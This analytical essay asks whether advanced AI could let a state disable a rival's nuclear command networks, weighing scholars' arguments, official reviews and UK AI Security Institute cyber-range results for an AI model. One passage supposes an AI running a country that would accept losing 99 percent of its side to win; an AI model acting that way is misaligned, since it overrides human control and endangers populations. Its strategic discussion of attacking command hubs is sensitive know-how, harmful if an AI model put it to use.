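Pimpale doubts that the victim could keep up for long, because he expects the side with better AI to answer countermeasures faster than the victim can devise them. He estimates that the leading side would need two to five years to turn a sufficient lead into a first-strike capability. This doesn't really contradict the essay's more cautious verdict on China, because Pimpale assumes that one country has gained a large lead, while the essay doubts that the United States could get one over China.

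### Whether anything less would do

Pimpale offers little support for the claim that only AGI or superintelligence would suffice. In his scenario, AI automates almost all low-expertise office work and most programming, and humans do whatever the AI is worse at. He describes the leading systems as "not necessarily superintelligent". He also points out that even infinitely capable AI would eventually stop speeding up research, because people could run experiments only so fast. If so, going from AGI to superintelligence might help less than expected.

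Whether Pimpale's systems already count as AGI depends on the definition. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of expert papers, notes in its introduction that most of the contributors' definitions require human-level performance or better across a general range of tasks, with some autonomy. Pimpale's systems might narrowly meet or miss that standard. But they are far broader than hacking tools, so supporters of the narrow-tools view can't cite him as support either.

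Aschenbrenner comes closer to saying that only superhuman AI would suffice. He writes that a few months could separate roughly human-level AI from substantially superhuman AI, and that such a lead could be decisive. This suggests that a state with superhuman AI would beat one with human-level AI. It doesn't show that human-level AI would fail against a nuclear power without comparable AI, and he also writes that "no godlike advances are necessary" for a decisive military advantage.

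History is a bigger problem for the claim. According to Pimpale, the United States briefly had nuclear primacy over the Soviet Union in the 1950s, meaning it could have destroyed the Soviet arsenal without suffering serious retaliation. In 1983 a secret US government study found that, under generous assumptions, a new missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. In the same decade, the United States could track almost all Soviet missile submarines. Some scholars think China had no credible deterrent against the United States until 2010. None of this depended on AGI. These were possible physical attacks, so they are weak evidence about whether a digital one would work, but they suggest that the capability an attacker needs depends heavily on how good the victim's forces are.

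The claim is more plausible if limited to a strong and alert opponent. Such a state can respond when it sees a rival getting better at one thing, such as finding submarines. If the rival's AI is improving sensors, missiles, interceptors and hacking all at once, the defender may have too much to fix in time. This seems to be the best argument that an attacker would need general AI. But a rich state might get similar breadth from many specialised systems and the engineers to combine them. Pimpale himself cites AlphaFold, a highly specialised Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, as an example of AI advancing a science.

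Pimpale, Aschenbrenner and the essay's author also consider the size of an AI lead very important. If they are right, a state with AGI might gain little against a rival that also has it, and a state with AI well short of AGI might be able to threaten a small nuclear power that has no advanced AI.

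## The case that deterrence would survive either kind of system

Those who doubt that any AI could reliably prevent nuclear retaliation think most obstacles have little to do with how intelligent the attacker's systems are. If they are right, it matters much less whether the attacker has narrow tools or AGI. Winter-Levy and Lalwani (2025) make this case in "The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?", a Foreign Affairs article that the Bulgarian site Fakti republished as *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence*. They give more detail in their 80,000 Hours interview.

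They accept that AI could bring a state large economic and military advantages, but argue that the state would still have to limit its demands on a nuclear-armed rival. Winter-Levy pointed out that the US and South Korean economies together are about a thousand times the size of North Korea's, yet the two countries still can't make North Korea do much. Goldstein and Salib argue similarly in their commentary for LawAI, a research institute, that if AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the winner of the race to build it will not "rule the world".

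Winter-Levy also doubts that a state with a working first-strike capability would necessarily get its way. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union when it was the only country with nuclear weapons, and its technological superiority did not bring victory in Vietnam or Afghanistan. These examples concern how governments use an advantage, so they don't help much in judging whether a digital first strike would work.

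### Obstacles that cleverness does not remove

Parts of the command system have physical protection. According to Winter-Levy and Lalwani, some command bunkers in China, Russia and the United States lie at least 700 metres down in solid rock. An attacker may know exactly where these bunkers are, but they would probably survive a direct nuclear hit, so using AI to improve its aim would not help. The curvature of the Earth helps protect command aircraft by limiting how far away a radar can track them.

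These measures protect against bombs, but a bunker still needs a link to the outside world, and a digital attack would target that link. The physical evidence therefore casts more doubt on a splendid first strike than on a digital one.

For software, Winter-Levy has other reasons for doubt. He expects nuclear command networks to be among the best protected that any state has, and expects defenders to use AI as well. An attacker would probably also need to stay inside the networks for a long time, and could be discovered on any day of it. The victim might take the intrusion for the start of a nuclear attack and fire first, so preparing to prevent retaliation could bring on the war. (He adds that nobody can test the malware on the real target.)

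The defender also has cheap ways to make its submarines and mobile launchers harder to find during any delay. It can hang nets over roads, build decoy vehicles or play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. None of this takes advanced AI, so even a state that is far behind in AI can leave an attacker unsure whether it has found every submarine and launcher.

Alex Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, argues more generally in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) that even a perfect intelligence would lose a good part of the time in a competition like war, because each side learns to be unpredictable. Suppose five launchers each have ten tunnels of their own to hide in, and the crews choose at random. An attacker with one missile per launcher has a 1 in 100,000 chance of hitting all five, however intelligent it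 is.

But an attacker doesn't have to guess if it can watch the launchers drive into the tunnels, or if it has fifty missiles. Weisiger's argument limits only what reasoning can achieve, not what an attacker could do with the better sensors and cheaper weapons that Pimpale and Aschenbrenner expect AI to provide.

Weisiger thinks cyberspace is where AGI could most plausibly outperform humans, but he still sees a large gap between fighting a cyberwar better and leaving the enemy defenceless. He notes that Russia has every reason to use its full cyber arsenal against Ukraine but has not disabled Ukrainian society. He also says AGI would have no reliable way around an air gap, the physical separation of a system from outside networks.

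Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists air-gapped command systems among the reasons even a superintelligence might struggle to undermine nuclear deterrence. He collects arguments on both sides and does not endorse all of them. An air gap does little to stop insiders, so this argument is weaker against a state with good spies.

### Retaliating after the network fails

Even if the attack on the network succeeded, the victim might still retaliate. The simplest fallback is to have duplicates, such as mobile and airborne command posts to replace fixed ones and successors to replace dead leaders. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that killing much of the line of succession and shutting down the internet would not stop an order from going out by hardened satellite or from a command aircraft. This works only if some of the duplicates don't share the flaw that disabled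 the originals.

A state's leaders can also delegate launch authority in advance, specifying who may launch without them and under what conditions. If an attacker then cuts the leaders off from their forces, those with delegated authority can still launch when the conditions are met.

Britain does this with written instructions. Lalwani explained that British submarine commanders have procedures for judging whether a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. If they decide that one has, they open a "letter of last resort" carried on board. The letter may contain the prime minister's instruction to retaliate, but an attacker cannot know whether it does.

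This is a serious problem for any attack that relies on cutting communications. An attacker can't hack a sheet of paper, and the commander doesn't have to act within half an hour. The attacker would have to find the submarine or, after destroying Britain, convince the crew that the country still existed.

The letters are less useful against an attack with no explosions. If hackers cut off the British government's communications without destroying the country, the condition for opening the letter would not be met. The attacker could then threaten a nuclear strike while the government was unable to order one, which is roughly what Goldstein and Salib fear. But carrying out the threat would give the commander grounds to open the letter, so the threat would not be very credible unless the attacker could also find the submarine.

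The Soviet Union's answer was a system called Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand. Accounts differ on how automatic it was. Winter-Levy says its designers meant it to retaliate automatically if it determined that the national leadership was gone. Iskander Rehman, a defence analyst, calls it "semiautomated" in his Modern War Institute essay and says that if a nuclear strike disabled the leaders' communications, it would bypass the normal layers of command and pass launch authority to lower levels. That sounds more like fast delegation than automatic launch.

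Perimeter's present state is less clear. Rehman writes that Moscow has "reportedly" maintained it, and Winter-Levy refers to it as a Cold War system. Neither says whether it is switched on, what evidence would set it off today or how much of the Russian arsenal it could launch. An attacker would have to plan for the possibility that it works. But Perimeter depends on equipment in a way that a letter does not, so the attacker could try to sabotage it along with everything else.

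North Korea has described a more dangerous arrangement. In 2022 it said that if a hostile attack put its nuclear command system in danger, a nuclear strike would follow "automatically and immediately". On a literal reading, the attack need not be nuclear or successful, so even a failed digital first strike could trigger the launch. North Korea may not have built anything that would do this, and it has an obvious interest in making people think it has.

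Like Goldstein and Salib, Winter-Levy and Lalwani think some of these arrangements risk unwanted launches. They worry that states which fear for their command systems will remove steps from the launch process or give launch authority to the crews of mobile launchers. They consider this especially risky in states with fewer resources and less experience of managing nuclear weapons, such as India and Pakistan. Horowitz (2026), writing in the Texas National Security Review, argues that states confident in their second strike are less likely to adopt AI in ways that raise the risk of escalation at machine speed. Fear of a digital first strike could therefore do a lot of harm even if nobody can carry one out.

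### Speed and the "wonder weapon"

An AI system might also win by acting faster than people can respond. Weisiger thinks people usually mean this when they speculate about "wonder weapons", and he gives a fully disarming cyberattack as one example. He agrees that such a weapon would change warfare but doubts that it would protect its owner from nuclear retaliation. He reasons that no rational government would attempt a disarming strike if nuclear weapons are easier to hide than to find and easier to launch than to stop, and if a single hit could be intolerable.

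The argument is sound if its conditions hold, but he assumes part of what is in dispute. His opponents think AI would make finding weapons easier than hiding them, or stopping them easier than launching them.

His other points about speed rely less on that assumption. New weapons quickly lead to countermeasures, such as the jamming and netting both sides in Ukraine now use against drones. He also expects many of the benefits of speed to arrive well before AGI, in which case AGI would add less than people imagine.

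In a digital first strike, speed would matter most against a victim who has to decide quickly. A President with 15 minutes to respond could lose most of that time to a fast, well-timed attack on the warning system, but a submarine commander with sealed instructions can wait for days. Speed would therefore help an attacker disrupt and delay a response, but would do little to help it disarm a state whose forces can wait.

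Rehman is more open than Weisiger to the idea of a wonder weapon. He thinks it "certainly possible" that superintelligence would give the first state to build it such a weapon, in which case the nuclear revolution would be a good comparison. But he considers it more likely that advanced AI will "accelerate and distort" deterrence without ending it. The bomb had immediate effects, whereas technologies with wide uses, such as electricity and the internet, took years or decades to spread.

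He also expects AI to help the side hiding its weapons. It could feed false images into an enemy's satellite data, or direct underwater drones that imitate a missile submarine. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* attributes a similar view to the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who thinks AI could become a "fog of war machine" and so help preserve deterrence. If so, a state's lead in finding its rival's weapons might be brief and hard to measure.

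But deception also helps attackers. The tools Rehman lists include deepfakes of key people in a country's nuclear chain of command. AI that is good at hiding a submarine from the enemy may also be good at misleading the people who give the submarine its orders.

### What the sceptics concede

Winter-Levy says that vulnerabilities in command networks "almost certainly exist", and he and Lalwani warn in their article that the risk could grow as states replace analogue equipment with digital. He also considers it an open question whether AI will help cyber attackers or defenders more. His doubt about a digital first strike comes from the number of things that would have to go right together, so evidence that AI is good at finding flaws would not by itself refute him.

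The interview is also somewhat dated on hacking. The summary *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* gives its recording date as 24 November 2025, months before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. In June 2026, Pimpale based his warning about confusing or delaying launch-on-warning systems on what Mythos can do. Those capabilities make delay look somewhat more plausible than it did at the time of the interview.

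Their larger concession is about the pace of AI progress. Lalwani said that a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from below human ability to far above it within weeks or months, "could really change the calculus". Their article mentions fully automated AI research as a possible cause. Winter-Levy thinks the outcome would depend on how fast AI progress turns into a military advantage and how fast the threatened states adapt.

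Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attacker needs three years to build a first-strike capability and its rival needs eighteen months to respond. If the rival notices after one year, it is safe with six months to spare. If it notices after two years, it is exposed for six months.

Whether a rival adapts in time therefore depends largely on whether it notices the threat. It would almost certainly notice an ocean full of new sensors or a huge missile-defence programme. But Winter-Levy points out that a rival might not notice the United States getting better at analysing the intelligence it already collects. The same seems true of hacking, because a model that gets much better at finding flaws doesn't look any different from outside. This makes the argument that rivals will adapt in time weaker for a digital first strike than for almost any other kind.

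Rehman also worries about this because he doubts that there will be evidence of superintelligence like the evidence of the first Soviet nuclear test. American and British aircraft collected radioactive particles from that test on paper filters, and some senior US officials still did not want to believe the result.

Winter-Levy thinks some constraints would remain even in a fast takeoff. AI cannot change the laws of physics, and armed forces are slow to test new technology and rewrite their doctrine. But slow institutions hold back the defender as well as the attacker, and he acknowledges that bureaucratic delay could create a dangerous period. Existing arrangements such as the letters of last resort are more reassuring because they work even if nobody sees the attack coming.

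### The objection that this assumes ordinary progress

People who expect superintelligence often think that analyses like these assume ordinary progress. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that automated military research could put the United States years, decades or even centuries ahead, leaving rivals without the time to adapt that they had with earlier inventions. A commenter complains that much of the existing writing treats AI as a "normal technology", one that spreads gradually as electricity did. The commenter says other writers agree that AGI is a big deal but won't consider what happens if it makes a country's industry grow exponentially.

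This criticism has some merit. The 80,000 Hours interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, remarked that most of the discussion had assumed fairly gradual progress. Winter-Levy cites an analysis by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years, but that forecast would mean little if decades of progress arrived in two or three years. Weisiger draws his lessons from the war in Ukraine and the German invasion of France in 1940, neither of which involved as large a gap in ability as his critics imagine.

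Winter-Levy and Lalwani discuss rapid progress at length and want governments to prepare for it, so it isn't fair to say that they ignore it. They also mention Geist's argument that some of the problems may be computationally intractable, meaning that solving them would take more computation than even an extremely advanced AI could manage. Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far.

Delaney suggests that an AI takeoff could be too slow to give the United States a decisive lead over China, or too fast for China to notice in time. He thinks a takeoff lasting months to years would probably give China time to respond. He estimates a roughly 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. But this estimate is about what China would believe, and it covers every way of losing power, including many unrelated to nuclear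 command.

The objection also gives weaker support to the case for a digital first strike than it may seem to, because even *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* predicts that the decisive pressure will come from better weapons and industry rather than from cutting command links.

Another commenter on that essay raises the possibility that an AI in charge of a country might accept losing 99 percent of its own side, because the surviving copies could rebuild. The sceptics mostly leave this out. The essay's author agrees that an agent that cares less about its potential losses would need a smaller lead before attacking. Deterrence could then fail even if the victim were fully able to retaliate.

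## How nuclear command networks are built, and how their weaknesses are changing

What a digital attack could achieve depends partly on how the command network is structured. If every order must pass through one command post, an attacker who disables that post can delay retaliation without attacking anything else. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, thinks most writing on cyberattacks and nuclear weapons has overlooked this. In her 2026 article in the Texas National Security Review, *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, she tries to work out which network structures are dangerous, and how.

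### Four kinds of network

Schneider treats a command system as a network of nodes, such as sensors, command posts and weapons, joined by links. A node with many links is a hub. She asks whether the network relies on a few large hubs with few paths between them or on many small nodes with many paths. She also asks whether it is entangled, meaning that nuclear and conventional forces share its sensors, links or command posts.

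She borrows from percolation theory, which studies how networks fall apart as they lose pieces. A network of many small nodes can lose a great many before it stops working. One with a few large hubs has a much lower threshold, and the loss of a single hub can spread through the rest. States build hubs anyway because hubs are efficient and easy to control, and a network that is resilient, efficient and tightly controlled all at once is complex and expensive. (Her example of a resilient network is the internet, which can survive the random loss of a huge number of nodes. An attacker would not choose its targets at random, so the comparison is a little generous.)

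The article distinguishes three ways a nuclear weapon might come to be used. Deliberate use is part of a state's strategy, as in a first strike. Inadvertent use grows out of a conventional war, usually because one side mistakes a conventional attack for the start of a nuclear one. In accidental use nobody has chosen to use nuclear weapons at all, for instance because someone misunderstands an order or a safety mechanism fails. Schneider matches these to the four possible kinds of network:

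| | Few large hubs, few paths | Many small nodes, many paths |
|---|---|---|
| **Entangled** | Highest chance of inadvertent use | Highest chance of accidental use |
| **Separate** | Highest chance of deliberate use | Most resilient to cyberattack, but least efficient and most expensive |

The important cell for a digital first strike is separate networks with large hubs, where the danger comes from the attacker's confidence. An attacker that expects to do lasting damage across the whole network has more reason to strike first, and separation adds to its confidence because it knows which network it is hitting.

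Entanglement creates different problems depending on the size and number of the nodes that nuclear and conventional forces share. If the nodes are large hubs, a state may attack one to win a conventional battle and damage its opponent's nuclear command in the process, which puts the opponent under pressure to escalate. If they are small and numerous, no single one is worth much to an attacker, but the network may be so complicated that its own operators can't predict what a fault will do.

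Schneider calls these hypotheses, and there have been no nuclear wars to test them on. The table lists which kind of nuclear use each network favours, but not how likely any kind is. It implies that separating nuclear from conventional systems would make misunderstandings less likely but, if the large hubs remained, would also make a first strike more tempting.

### Sensors, weapons and command

For most of the nuclear age, missile warning relied on a few satellites that were rarely used for conventional operations, so losing even some of them would have been devastating. Today a digitally advanced state has many kinds of sensor sending data to shared processing centres. Schneider thinks an attack on any one sensor would achieve little. Attacking many at once would require a separate way into each, and the software that combines their data can discard readings that don't match the others.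 But the processing centres are few and valuable, and she thinks a successful attack on them could blind a state just before a nuclear strike.

A simplified calculation shows why the centres matter so much. Suppose ten sensors report to one centre, and an attacker has an independent 1 in 10 chance of disabling each sensor. The attacker's chance of disabling all ten is 1 in 10 billion. Even if the centre were better protected, so that the attacker had only a 1 in 100 chance of disabling it, the centre would still be by far the better target.

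American history also shows how much depends on the computers behind the sensors. Hays describes two false alarms in which the US warning system reported Soviet attacks and nuclear forces went on heightened alert. A training tape caused the one in 1979, and a faulty computer chip caused the one in 1980.

Still, shutting down a processing centre is easier than keeping it shut. Schneider expects most such attempts to have only short-lived effects because the sites should have backups, so the attacker would need to be ready to fire almost immediately. That could contribute to delay, but it is a long way from disarmament. (She worries more about attacks that leave a centre running but make its operators distrust the data.)

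Nuclear weapons, unlike sensors, have become less numerous. The United States and Russia have fewer than they did during the Cold War, and France can deliver its own only by submarine and aircraft. Having fewer weapons makes each loss matter more and encourages states to use the same aircraft for both nuclear and conventional missions. Having several types of weapon gives some protection, because an attacker has to develop a different attack for each, which is slow and expensive.

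That protection disappears if different weapons share a flaw. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when supposedly independent systems fail from one shared cause. Schneider thinks that a state with lasting access to such a flaw in many of its rival's weapons might risk a first strike, confident that the rival could not retaliate. This is the closest scenario she discusses to disarmament by software alone, but she thinks it would take years of planning and an extraordinarily rare and difficult operation. An AI system that is good at finding flaws might shorten part of that work, but the attacker would still need a way to exploit them.

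States deliberately keep the number of command nodes small, because each additional person or place able to issue a launch order gives a rogue officer another opportunity for misuse. The network therefore has only a handful of command nodes with few links, and orders flow in one direction. If these nodes fail, warnings from the sensors reach nobody and the crews receive no orders, which is why Schneider considers them the most dangerous to lose. She also considers them the hardest to attack, since they have few outside connections and states protect those heavily, but an attacker that did get in would have what she calls "near-perfect targets".

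She may slightly understate what the United States could still do after losing its ground command posts. Hays writes that an officer on an airborne command post can direct nuclear operations under classified procedures, and that aircraft can send launch commands to missiles in silos. Outsiders can't tell how well these arrangements would work under attack.

Schneider uses "most dangerous" for attacks on weapons, on command nodes and on data, which is confusing until one separates an attack's consequences from its likelihood. Losing the command nodes or the weapons would do the most harm, but she expects attacks on data to be more common. Overall, she doubts that cyber operations will have the "Armageddon effects" many people fear. She gives good reasons to take disruption seriously but considers anything close to disarmament a remote possibility.

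### How long the damage would last

Lindsay doubts that cyber operations can do much lasting harm even when they reach their target. Unlike a nuclear weapon, which does severe, irreversible damage very quickly, a cyber operation generally does little or none, and the victim can often repair the effects after discovering it. Almost every operation also needs custom engineering and a lot of intelligence about its target. Stuxnet, the malware that the United States and Israel used against Iran's uranium enrichment, took many years of preparation, though it targeted only the production of nuclear fuel. Lindsay expects the command system of a working nuclear force to be even harder to attack.

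Erik Gartzke, who has written with Lindsay on this subject, reaches a similar conclusion. According to Schneider's summary, Gartzke thinks most cyber effects are too limited physically to play more than a minor role in nuclear politics.

This argument is strong against disarmament but weaker against delay. An hour is a short outage for a network, but it is longer than an intercontinental missile's flight. The attacker would still need to be able to count on that hour, and Lindsay gives a reason to doubt that it could. Networks change once a war starts, because fighting damages some parts and the defender switches to modes of operation it has held in reserve. An attacker could lose access in the first days of a war that it had built up over years of peace.

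An attacker that knows this has a reason to act early, while its access still works. Weak cyber capabilities can therefore be destabilising, and Lindsay thinks secrecy makes the problem worse. A nuclear threat works because the opponent knows about the weapons, whereas an opponent that learns of a cyber capability can change its systems to defeat it. If a state secretly gains the ability to disable its rival's command network, it can't use this to make the rival back down, because revealing the ability would ruin it. Both states then stand firm, the rival because it still believes in its deterrent and the attacker because it believes that deterrent is broken.

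Lindsay calls this the "cyber commitment problem" and considers it the most dangerous of the 21 paths to escalation he lists. He admits that its plausibility is debatable, because a well-protected command system would be hard to disable. But the attacker's belief that it has a successful digital first strike ready may be enough to cause a war, even if the strike would fail.

The American Cold War programme Canopy Wing is a precedent for frightening an opponent this way. It combined electronic warfare with information operations to degrade Soviet control of nuclear and conventional forces. Warsaw Pact officials learned of it through espionage, and according to one account Lindsay quotes, it "sent ice-cold shivers down our spines".

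Lindsay wrote in 2019, and AI has become much better at software since then. The custom engineering he describes is probably the part AI can make easiest. But he lists other requirements, such as rehearsing the operation, learning how the victim's officers would cope with a degraded system, and checking that the intrusion hasn't been discovered. These depend on intelligence about a particular organisation, and he thought even the main American spy agencies would find them difficult. More compute for a hacking tool would not supply that intelligence by itself. He also expects only a state with nuclear weapons or comparable insurance to take the risk, because it would need something to fall back on if the operation failed.

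### Sharing with conventional forces

James Acton, a nuclear security expert, worries about attacks that nobody intends as a first strike. He argues that in a conventional war between the United States and either China or Russia, each side would have strong reasons to attack the other's command and communications systems, some of which also serve nuclear forces. Over the course of the war, these attacks could badly degrade one side's nuclear command even if its opponent was only trying to win the conventional fighting. The victim might then think a nuclear attack was coming.

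Hays illustrates how far the sharing has gone with an American satellite network that is certified for nuclear use but mostly carries conventional communications.

Acton's argument requires only disruption, and no AI at all, let alone AGI. People disagree about how dangerous sharing is. According to Schneider, it matters most when the shared nodes are large hubs, because few states would bother to attack one small node among hundreds. She reports that Lindsay and the political scientist Joseph Nye see a possible benefit, since attackers may hold back when civilian and military systems depend on each other. Studies of past cyber operations also find little sign that such operations make crises more violent. That is mildly reassuring, but attacks on power grids or ordinary military networks are poor evidence about how a state would react to losing part of its nuclear command.

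For a state planning a digital first strike, entanglement means that more of its attacks would affect nuclear command in some way, but the effects would be harder to predict. This unpredictability makes an entangled network a bad target for a state that needs to be sure no launch order gets through, though it hardly matters to one that only wants to cause trouble.

### What official reviews have found

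The best-known official warning about American systems is *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013), a report by the Defense Science Board, a committee that gives the Secretary of Defense independent advice. After an 18-month study, the board concluded that the United States "cannot be confident" that its critical computer systems would work under attack by a sophisticated and well-resourced opponent, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. CNAS, a Washington think tank, quotes the board as saying that defending confidently against the most sophisticated attacks was not possible with the technology of the time.

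The board wanted the military to accept this and plan around it. AFCEA's *U.S. Defense Science Board Calls for Segmented Force Cyber Defense* describes the board's proposal to divide up the armed forces so that key parts could survive a comprehensive cyberattack. Nuclear forces were among the parts the board most wanted to protect. The National Interest's *A Cyber-Survivable Military* (2013), an article on the proposal, uses the phrase "cyber first strike".

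This is weaker evidence for a digital first strike than it may sound. The board stopped gathering information in August 2012, and its reports don't necessarily represent the Pentagon's official position. The finding concerns critical military systems in general. A lack of confidence that a system would work also doesn't mean it would fail, though a government would want that confidence for deterrence.

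The board has addressed nuclear command more directly in other work. In one study, it expressed "deep concerns" about cyber and electronic threats to the command systems the President would use in a national crisis, according to Inside Defense. In another, it advised against making new nuclear weapons systems "networked by default", Federal News Network reports. James Miller, who co-chaired that second study, told senators that American nuclear forces need to function even after the most advanced cyberattack, which he called "not a simple task".

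The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, has published more specific findings, but mostly about systems related to nuclear command. FedScoop's *Watchdog report identifies cybersecurity failings at National Nuclear Security Administration* describes the GAO's findings on the agency that maintains American warheads. The agency had fully implemented only four of six basic cybersecurity requirements in its traditional computer systems, including those it uses to design weapons. Poor security there could help a spy, but it is only weak evidence about whether an order to retaliate would reach a submarine.

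The warheads themselves seem less exposed. According to HSToday's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity*, officials told the GAO that today's warheads generally contain little information technology at risk because they are old. Newer warheads, due to enter the stockpile after 2030, may contain more. This fits Goldstein and Salib's point that nobody can hack the weapons directly, but suggests that it may become less true.

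In January 2026, the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Project Announcement* (2026) opened an audit of how effectively the Pentagon has reduced cybersecurity risks to "high-risk" NC3 systems. This may be the most relevant review, but its results are still to come. The announcement shows that the inspector general thinks the question deserves checking, 13 years after the Defense Science Board's warning, but it isn't evidence that anything is wrong.

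No comparable public information seems to exist about Russia or China. In a rough assessment from 2019, Lindsay rates the United States, Russia and China as all facing a moderate risk of nuclear escalation through cyber operations, because they have large arsenals, competent cyber defences or both. He worries most about lopsided rivalries, such as the one between the United States and North Korea, where a small arsenal with weak cyber defences faces a much stronger attacker. An outsider can learn almost nothing from this assessment about how many hubs the Chinese command system has, or how much of it also serves conventional forces.

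This gap matters a lot for the debate about AI because Pimpale, Aschenbrenner and their critics mostly imagine the United States attacking Russia or China, while nearly all the public evidence concerns American systems. Russian and Chinese systems may not have the same faults, but the lack of published audits doesn't show that they are sounder.

### Replacing old equipment

According to GAO, the United States is renewing nearly all its nuclear capabilities, most of which date from the Cold War. In written testimony to the House of Representatives, Gebara (2026) said that the Air Force's part of this work includes missiles, aircraft and the command architecture. He said that adversaries' progress in cyber capabilities is one of the pressures on American forces.

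Digital replacements for analogue equipment can be faster and more resilient, but also more exposed to hackers. Hays sees a growing risk as the military connects old systems to new ones. If he is right, the risk may be greatest midway through the transition, when the military depends on both.

Modernisation also changes the structure of the network. General John Hyten, a former head of US Strategic Command, called the existing missile-warning satellites "big, fat, juicy targets", and the military now plans to spread missile warning across many more satellites in different orbits. In Schneider's terms, that replaces a few large nodes with many small ones. Meanwhile, the ground systems that combine the satellites' data are becoming more complex and handling more functions. The sensors are therefore getting harder to disable, while the network depends more on the software and centres that process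 their data.

More sensors don't automatically give leaders a warning they can trust. Today's missile-warning satellites have gone through nuclear certification, a formal process to ensure that a system does exactly what its designers intended, even in an extreme crisis. Many newer systems have not. Hays writes that the military is deploying them faster than it is working out how to certify them, and he asks how much weight officers should give their data. An attacker would find it hard to disable hundreds of uncertified sensors, but officers might also hesitate to act on their data.

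AI could both reduce and add to these weaknesses. It could help a warning system tell missiles from space debris or reflected sunlight, and Schneider thinks it could maintain a usable picture after some sensors fail. But operators may not understand how the software reached its answer, which makes an error harder to recognise. Hays says the United States has not explicitly decided to put AI into the critical decision points of NC3. In 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to the President's decisions on nuclear use.

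That promise does not rule out AI at earlier stages. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026) argues that AI is already entering intelligence analysis, cyber operations and decision support. If leaders rely on AI-produced assessments, or have too little time to do otherwise, it is unclear how much control they really have. An attacker could then target the software, as RAND's experts feared could happen with AI advisers.

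### Finding and repairing flaws with AI

Defenders can use AI to look for flaws too. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic has given Claude Mythos Preview to companies that use it to find and fix flaws before attackers find them. This could help nuclear command indirectly, to the extent that newer military systems use the same commercial software. It would do less for older, purpose-built equipment unless the military ran a similar programme.

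A military that did so would have a real advantage over an attacker. It has the designs and a working copy of each system, and can test them as often as it likes, whereas an attacker may have to guess how much of each system works. But leaks may have reduced this advantage. The Defense Science Board found in 2013 that the Pentagon and its contractors had already suffered "staggering losses of system design information", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

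AI might also help a network recover during an attack. Hays describes a Pentagon research programme on software that defends networks autonomously, and he thinks such tools could notice a disruption and reroute messages much faster than people could. He also sees a medium level of risk, because an automatic system might cause disruption itself by rerouting messages around someone who needs to take part in the decision.

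The larger problem is that flaws still have to be repaired after they are found, so AI that speeds up both sides' searches equally can leave the defender worse off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a defender needs 12 months to find a certain flaw and 18 months to repair and recertify the system. An attacker, who knows less about the system, needs 36 months to find the same flaw. The defender finishes the repair after 30 months, six months before the attacker finds the flaw. Now suppose AI makes both searches twelve times faster but doesn't speed up the repair. The defender finds the flaw after one month and finishes the repair after 19. The attacker finds it after three months and has 16 months to use it.

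The example assumes that the attacker can examine the system at all, and that the defender sits still until the repair is finished. In practice the defender could disconnect the affected part or use another route in the meantime. The public record also says little about how quickly the military repairs software in nuclear command systems. What it does show is that replacing the equipment is slow:

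- The Navy is extending the life of the aircraft that relay orders to submarines until fiscal year 2038, according to the Congressional Research Service.
- Congress has withheld some Air Force funds until the service reports on how it will acquire a future airborne command post, as the Congressional Research Service also notes.
- An older GAO review found that the Pentagon had put off developing key satellite terminals for bombers by several years, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.
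- The GAO's latest annual review of weapons programmes, which ExchangeMonitor (2026) covered in July, found mixed progress on nuclear modernisation. Defense Daily reports that the new Sentinel missile still has significant cost, schedule and design problems.

Hays partly blames organisation for the delay. Strategic Command has led the NC3 enterprise since 2018, but too many other bodies still share responsibility for it. AI can't do much about that. The delay does at least keep some of the old, unfamiliar equipment in service longer.

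Schneider writes that states with vulnerable hubs can either build several overlapping hubs, which is safer but costs the most, or keep the hubs they have and defend them better. AI-assisted repair belongs to the cheaper option, and she points out that it is difficult to prove such defences will hold. Even a model that finds 500 flaws may have missed others. Extra hubs don't require the same proof, as long as they differ enough that one flaw can't disable them all. Lindsay recommends variety for the same reason, although it makes a system harder to put together. Defenders could accidentally undermine that variety if they used one AI model to check every route, because any flaw the model tended to miss could remain in all of them.

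The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed state to carry out new "fail-safe reviews" that take AI into account. These are comprehensive, independent and periodic checks on whether nuclear systems are as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. Isabelle Williams, who wrote the proposal, argues that earlier reviews may have relied on assumptions that no longer hold, for example that systems behave largely as their designers intended and that people can test them adequately. She adds that developers of advanced AI generally don't understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators and policymakers don't understand advanced AI.

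Such reviews could find weaknesses that a digital first strike would exploit, but their main purpose is to enforce the "never" requirement. Reviewers who considered only that requirement might recommend extra checks before launch, which would make the "always" requirement harder to meet.

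## What AI hacking systems can do, and what more compute buys

Lindsay doubted in 2019 that cyber operations could do much lasting harm, partly because each one needs custom engineering. AI systems can now do some of that engineering without human help. The most useful public measurements of their hacking ability come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, and scores on its tests rose quickly during 2026. The AISI tests described here measure general hacking ability. None involved a nuclear command system, so they don't show how much of that ability would carry over to one.

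### Three simulated networks

AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to take over. One of them, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a small company that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Anthropic's Mythos was the first model to finish the attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

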